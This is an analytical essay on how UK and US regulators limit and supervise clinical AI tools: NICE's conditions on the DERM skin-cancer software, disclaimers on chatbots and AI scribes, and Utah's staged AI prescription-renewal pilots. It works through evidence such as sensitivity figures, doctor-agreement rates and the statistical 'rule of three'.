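The committee saw no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than a dermatologist, but neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. DERM cleared far fewer harmless lesions than a dermatologist who saw the patient in person.

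About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM, which can't assess lesions under hair or nails, on mucous membranes, or on the palms and soles. Lesions on the palms and soles are more common among Black and Asian patients, who were nearly absent from the trials. Black participants made up 1% of one study and none of the other. NICE therefore requires a clinician to review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. It also asks for regular monitoring of accuracy and an annual report from the company, and can withdraw its support.

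NHS England adds that patients must give informed consent, and that a new site should consider a second reader until it has confidence in the process. A second reader can catch missed cancers, but may also keep many people without cancer on the urgent pathway. Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 lesions, 60 of them cancers, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. It clears about 660 people, three of whom have cancer. NICE cites an estimate that a second reader would raise sensitivity to about 98%, which would find roughly two of the three. But at two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, they would keep 150 or more people on the urgent pathway for each extra cancer found. That may be justified for melanoma, which can spread and kill, but not for basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly.

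The limits have since loosened. According to NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, in March 2026 NICE stopped treating a direct comparison of DERM with remote dermatologists as essential, but it still rated the evidence on black and brown skin as limited. In June Skin Analytics (2026) announced a version of DERM certified for use with a standard smartphone, whereas NICE had assessed images taken through the special lens.

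In October the company announced that DERM would go live in all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, in addition to 25 trusts already using it. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the company's own monitoring, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and "rules out" cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. If the second figure refers to the people it clears, about one in 200 of them has cancer. The South East contract runs for three years from this autumn, past the end of NICE's evidence period in 2028. NICE had advised hospitals to consider that date when agreeing the length of contracts.

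### Limits that exist only in words

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People who feel ill still ask it about their symptoms, and nothing in the product prevents them from doing so.

Warnings have also become rare in the answers themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of chatbot answers to medical questions with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% among models of 2022 to about 1% among those of 2025. The share fell almost as far for interpretations of medical images. A user who gets a fluent reading of a mammogram with no warning has less reason to doubt it. However, a general warning would not have shown which answers were wrong, and a defender of the change could say that the models had become more accurate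 and that people stop reading a warning they see every time.

The MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk. In its guidance on AI scribes, it expects makers to design a danger out first, then add other protection, and rely on a warning last. One example in the guidance is a scribe with an optional "generated insights" button that suggests diagnoses. This product is a medical device even though the maker displays a warning that the insights do not replace ordinary diagnosis. A scribe that files its own notes and orders tests without a clinician is also a medical device.

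Scribes that stay outside device law also rely on a written limit, the maker's stated intention that a clinician will review each draft. Their status does not depend on whether clinicians do so. A GP who files 30 notes unread at the end of a clinic has misused the scribe, but under the guidance, misuse does not in itself create a new intended purpose. Neither does an unintended output, such as a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. The MHRA expects makers to design against both, but it has little power to insist once a scribe is outside device law. Scribes often omit or invent facts, so the review is the main safeguard, and only the clinician and the hospital are left to enforce it.

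Until this year, suppliers needed a Class I registration to join the NHS's list of scribes, according to the Royal College of Physicians. Dropping this requirement removes less oversight than it might seem to, because no outside body tests Class I products. But makers of registered devices must report serious incidents to the MHRA, while makers of exempt scribes do not have to. The trade association techUK welcomed the ruling in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) because it makes the position clear, though clinicians may find it less clear. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint about scribes on sale in Britain, points out that clinicians have little help in verifying suppliers' claims about their regulatory status.

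Hospitals can turn some disclaimers into enforceable limits. For example, they could buy only AI scribes that cannot file a draft until a clinician has opened it, though this would not ensure that the clinician reads it. According to HTN, the British commission on AI regulation wants contracts to state which risk controls the maker and the provider must each supply, so that front-line staff do not carry the whole burden.

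### What narrow limits leave open

The main benefit of limiting a tool to one narrow task is that it can be tested. For software that checks for one disease and gives one of two answers, 198 patients with retinopathy were enough to estimate sensitivity to within about six percentage points. A chatbot would need a similar trial for every illness people ask about. Exclusions also prevent the software from being used on kinds of cases it has never encountered.

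Limiting a tool to a narrow task or adding a disclaimer does not make it accurate on the cases it still handles. The Epic sepsis alarm looked for one condition in hospital patients and still missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed each had a fixed task and an unchanged model, and all four became less accurate. DERM's algorithm is fixed too, but the phones, the staff who take the photographs and the patients whom GPs refer will all change.

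Written limits also don't prevent off-label use, meaning use outside the approved purpose. American doctors may legally use a device that way, and a clinic that photographs a patient with blurred vision will still get a result. Health services can go beyond a recommendation too. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that nothing bars the use of DERM in primary care, where the company already operates, although NICE assessed it only for patients whom a GP had referred. Patients in primary care include people with cancers that do not look suspicious to a GP, so sensitivity measured on referred lesions may overstate how well DERM detects cancer in this group. The company also describes NICE's risk conditions as guidance that hospitals can consider locally, which is legally correct and means the conditions have little force. The company's handling of black and brown skin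 is a better model, because the platform automatically sends patients with the darkest skin types to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them, and staff don't have to remember the rule.

A clear result from a narrow tool can reassure people about conditions the tool didn't check for. A clear result from LumineticsCore doesn't rule out glaucoma, which is why the FDA still wants patients to have full eye examinations at 40 and 60. A dermatologist who sees a patient about a mole on her arm might also notice a melanoma on her back, which DERM would not be shown. However, the experts who advised NICE acknowledged that dermatologists rarely have time for a full-body check.

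Letting DERM decide alone also removes the person most likely to notice a mistake. Patients whom DERM clears seldom have a biopsy, so its accuracy figures are open to verification bias. NICE reports that Skin Analytics gives hospitals a discount for sharing biopsy results, but most of those come from patients the software flagged. To look for missed cancers, a hospital could ask dermatologists to reread a random sample of cleared images. If one cleared patient in 200 has cancer, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five, and dermatologists looking at the same photographs would miss some of them. Matching every discharged patient against the national cancer registry a year or two later would find more of the missed cancers, but by then thousands more people would have been through the system.

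## Prescribing pilots that loosen supervision in stages

In Utah's pilots, doctors check every prescription the software issues at first, and fewer as it treats more patients. The limits on a tool such as DERM, by contrast, mostly concern which patients it may assess. Three companies have pilot agreements with the state. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, Legion Health's renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's has written first prescriptions for acne since October 2026. Britain's proposed L-plates scheme is similar in principle, but Utah's pilots are already treating patients.

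### What Utah waived

State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time and study the results. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft".

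Under the agreement, Doctronic's software may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The state's licensing division will not take action over this against the company or a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Injured patients can still sue. The waiver lasts 12 months from signing, although the service started only in January 2026. The state can extend the waiver once, by up to a year.

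Utah cannot waive federal law. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but this does not settle whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA authorisation.

The approved list has 192 entries, from blood pressure tablets and antidepressants to vitamin E. It excludes controlled substances (drugs with a risk of abuse, such as opioids), injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The list still includes metformin and statins, although recent kidney or liver tests are relevant for these drugs, according to the same memo.

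### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She proves her identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle. The software reads the label, matches the name to hers and queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If the software finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it must pass her case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

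The AI system asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue tests. It then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to change the dose or start a new drug, and after a limited number of renewals she has to see a clinician. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor.

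These checks depend heavily on what the woman knows and mentions. Surescripts would show that she collected her tablets in June, but not that a hospital told her in July to stop taking them. In May 2026 the state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record. It decided that a strict rule would shut out too many people, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse both to explain why.

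The memo also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list. Before renewing a blood thinner, the software would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any positive answer would go to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days, and a doctor would see the patient at about day 90. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, lists changes to the pilot that include removing one drug, improving access to records and clarifying the process for certain drugs.

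### How supervision loosens

Doctronic's signed agreement requires doctors to review every decision before it reaches the pharmacy "for the first 250 patients processed through the system", and it sets no separate count for any drug class. Published accounts differ on what these reviews cover. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, for example, describes them as the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

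The list has nine drug classes, so counting by class would have required about 2,250 reviews before the software could act alone on all of them. The actual rule counts 250 patients across all classes, and most of them could be taking blood pressure tablets. Only five of the 192 entries on the list are blood thinners or antiplatelet drugs such as clopidogrel. If requests were spread evenly over the list, doctors would review about seven for these drugs before the software began renewing them without prior approval.

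A Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet describes Legion's stages, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 prescriptions |
| Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th |
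| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

Legion's software must agree with the reviewing doctors more than 98% of the time to leave the first stage and more than 99% of the time to leave the second. Doctronic's agreement lists measures for each phase, including how often the software matches doctors' decisions, but sets no pass mark. In April 2026 the state wrote that the second phase could not begin without evidence of consistent safety, which leaves officials to judge what counts as consistent.

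Doctronic must report monthly on how many requests its software accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed, with excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision, which would help with a look-back. But the agreement exempts the software from telehealth providers' usual duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient's next doctor may therefore have to rely on the pharmacy's records to learn that an AI system renewed the drug.

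### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first phase. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the cases the first had queried. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate.

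The reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number. The first phase covers 250 patients, so the results probably come from no more than that, unless the state extended the phase. If there were 250 cases, the percentages would work out roughly as follows.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 180 |
| First doctor agreed | 164 |
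| First doctor had a query, second doctor approved | 11 |
| Neither doctor approved | 5 |
| Software referred the case to a doctor | 70 |
| Doctor agreed with the referral | 48 |
| Doctor thought the referral too cautious | 22 |

Five unapproved renewals out of 180 is 2.8%, and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

The 97% also comes from a second reading that could raise the figure but never lower it, because the second doctor read only the cases that the first had queried. A second doctor would probably have queried some of the 164 approved cases too. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another, which is a fairer comparison. Legion's pass mark of 98% does not account for how often doctors agree with one another. Doctronic's 91% would have failed that mark, and its 97% would have narrowly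 missed it.

Agreement rates look better when most requests are easy. On these figures, the doctors would have renewed about 74% of all the prescriptions, including those they thought the software had been too cautious in referring. A program that approved everything would have agreed with them about 74% of the time, compared with about 85% for Doctronic's software across approvals and referrals.

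After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and the doctors as minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave had found possible weaknesses, but the state thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state has since started an independent evaluation, but no results appear to be public yet.

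About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan only in writing.

### Agreement with a doctor is not safety

Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril has developed kidney disease since her last blood test, and the drug is now raising her potassium to a dangerous level. She feels well and reports no side effects, so the software recommends renewal. A doctor reads the conversation, finds nothing wrong and approves the renewal. She collapses a week later, but the state's data count the case as agreement between the doctor and the software.

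The doctor and the software made the same mistake because they had the same information. The state's 91% figure measures whether renewals looked right given the information the software had gathered, so it doesn't account for questions the software should have asked but didn't. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's software cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. Reviewers may also approve renewals too readily because of automation bias.

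A disagreement, though, may be harmless. A doctor who wants a cholesterol test before renewing a statin is being careful, but a patient who gets the statin a month before the test will almost certainly be fine. An agreement rate gives this disagreement the same weight as a missed drug interaction that causes a bleed in the brain.

To measure safety, the state would have to follow patients for months after their renewals, count hospital admissions and abnormal tests, and compare the results with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. The agreement doesn't require this. Doctronic has to report harm it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with high potassium has no particular reason to tell the company that renewed her tablets. When the state reviewed the pilot after three months, it had no robust evidence of benefit either, because it had scheduled most outcome measures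 for later phases, when doctors will check the fewest cases before patients get their drugs.

### Nolla's first prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their medical history, and the app scores how severe their acne is. For mild or moderate acne, it can prescribe a cream or other topical treatment. Severe or complex cases go to a doctor. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay $4.99 for a subscription and check in weekly, and that those who do not improve see a clinician by video.

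KSL describes the stages slightly differently than Bruce does, counting patients rather than prescriptions. It reports that doctors review "approximately 500" more after the first 100, which would make about 600 in all.

Doctronic's software repeats a decision that a doctor has already made, while Nolla's makes the diagnosis itself. It could mistake rosacea or another skin condition for acne, and some acne creams irritate rosacea. But the drugs Nolla prescribes are much less dangerous than those on Doctronic's list. An unsuitable cream will usually leave a patient with sore skin for a few weeks, and the weekly check-in gives the company a chance to notice the problem.

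Utah also appears to have learned from the first pilot. Doctronic's public terms of service claimed that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt the pilot from the cap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, forbids terms that limit the company's liability for harm caused by the software's outputs. It also provides for state-vetted outside auditors. Nolla's 12 months start the day its product becomes available, so it does not lose time as Doctronic did.

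Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. He hopes to offer the service to patients from age 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. The company is also exploring birth control. A good record with acne cream would be weak evidence of how safely the service could handle any of these, because a urinary infection can spread to the kidneys, and some contraceptive pills raise the risk of stroke in women with certain kinds of migraine.

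### What a run without errors can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest plausible rate is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

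p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Stage | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's first stage | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's first phase | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | End of Nolla's second stage | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's second phase | 0.24% | 24 |

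These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, reviewers would need 30,000 cases with no serious errors. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, or 1.9% after 250 cases.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits in the table double, and 250 reviews with no serious error found are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.4%.

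It also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. Doctors might see about seven patients on blood thinners in Doctronic's first phase, and even if they found no errors, the error rate for such patients could be as high as 35%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the 3 ÷ n shortcut is too rough for so few cases.) The state could fix this by counting patients separately for each risky class of drugs. It could also have doctors approve every blood thinner renewal in advance for longer, which would add little work because the list has few of those drugs.

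The software must stay the same too. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors thought 31% of its referrals were too cautious. That would spare some patients a wait, but the earlier clean record would belong to a more cautious version, so the count should start again. The state seems aware of the risk. In its data sheet, it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

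Sampling in the last phase will find rare errors slowly, as in the earlier triage chatbot example. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month with a serious error rate of 0.24%, doctors who checked 5% of them would find a serious error about every eight months.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose, and check for side effects and new interactions, and that patients who renew without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

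The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was approving every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan, and that officials could cancel it if it proved unsafe. This is a good answer for the first phase, when a doctor can prevent most of the harm the software might do, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, which were the point of the pilot.

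The Board was right that the state should have consulted it earlier. In May, four months after launch, the state proposed tighter rules on flecainide, blood thinners and steroids, partly in response to public comments from members of its medical and pharmacy boards. A defender of the pilot could reply that the first phase is meant to find such problems, and that the state found them while doctors were still approving everything. The state has since formed a joint working group with the Board, and members of the Board took part in planning Nolla's pilot.

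Ordinary practice often falls short of the careful reassessment that the Board says every renewal gets. The state's memo notes that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah already lets pharmacists give emergency refills of many drugs without a doctor's approval. But the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and a long medical record matters most in treating chronic disease.

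Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, backed the call for suspension. It argues that temporary review by doctors leads to software that acts alone, that busy reviewers may approve renewals without properly checking them, and that little independent evidence supports these systems. It wants doctors to remain accountable for each renewal and companies to keep records good enough for an investigation. The American College of Physicians made the narrower request that renewals not become autonomous until independent evidence shows that autonomous renewals are safe and effective.

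Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, takes a more favourable view of the pilot. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, finds that it has meaningful safeguards and addresses real obstacles, such as cost and too few clinicians, though Public Citizen cites the warnings in the same article. TechTarget reports that Mello thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, and fears "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted product and they receive less scrutiny than the original did. Utah lists Mello as a member of its advisory group on healthcare AI.

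Scope creep is a practical concern in Utah, where officials have asked the Medical Licensing Board to help them evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for licensing AI under common standards, according to TechTarget. The state's slides include a version of this among their long-term ideas. FDA evaluation would serve as the software's training, and the system would also include a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement.

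### The cost of delay

The main argument for the pilots is that waiting harms patients. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. A new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and someone whose prescription runs out in the meantime may stop taking the drug. Doctronic and the state cite an estimate that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting the prescription.

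That would be about 37,500 deaths a year nationally and about 375 in Utah, based on its share of the population. Faster renewals could prevent only a fraction of them. The 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewals don't lower the price. People who miss doses also tend to differ in other ways from people who don't, so some would have died anyway.

Public Citizen replies that a shortage cannot justify weakening safeguards. As a general principle this goes too far, because a safeguard that leaves people without their tablets also costs lives. The comparison that matters is

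share of users who would have gone without × chance of serious harm from the gap

against the extra chance of serious harm from an AI renewal. Suppose 10% of users would otherwise have run out, and 1% of those gaps would have led to something like a stroke. The pilot would then prevent serious harm in 0.1% of users. To show that its errors harm fewer people than that, reviewers would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Doctronic's first two phases provide 1,250.

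Both percentages in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The state acknowledges that it doesn't know how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients. A man with no doctor and two days of tablets left has far more to gain than somebody who prefers an app to a phone call. Doctronic could ask every user what they would have done without the service, at almost no cost.

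The balance also varies by drug. Missing a statin for a month or renewing one without a blood test does little harm. With a blood thinner, either mistake can be deadly. A man who runs out of apixaban on a Friday may have a stroke before he can see a doctor, but if he has started taking ibuprofen every day, renewing the apixaban could cause a serious bleed. A pharmacist's emergency refill could get him through the weekend without AI, if a pharmacy nearby is open and he knows to ask.

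Suspending the first phase would have given up quick renewals to avoid a risk that doctors were already checking for. Moving to the second phase is much harder to justify on the evidence so far, because patients will then start taking drugs that no doctor has yet approved. The same step is easier to defend for acne cream, since mistakes and delays usually do little harm.
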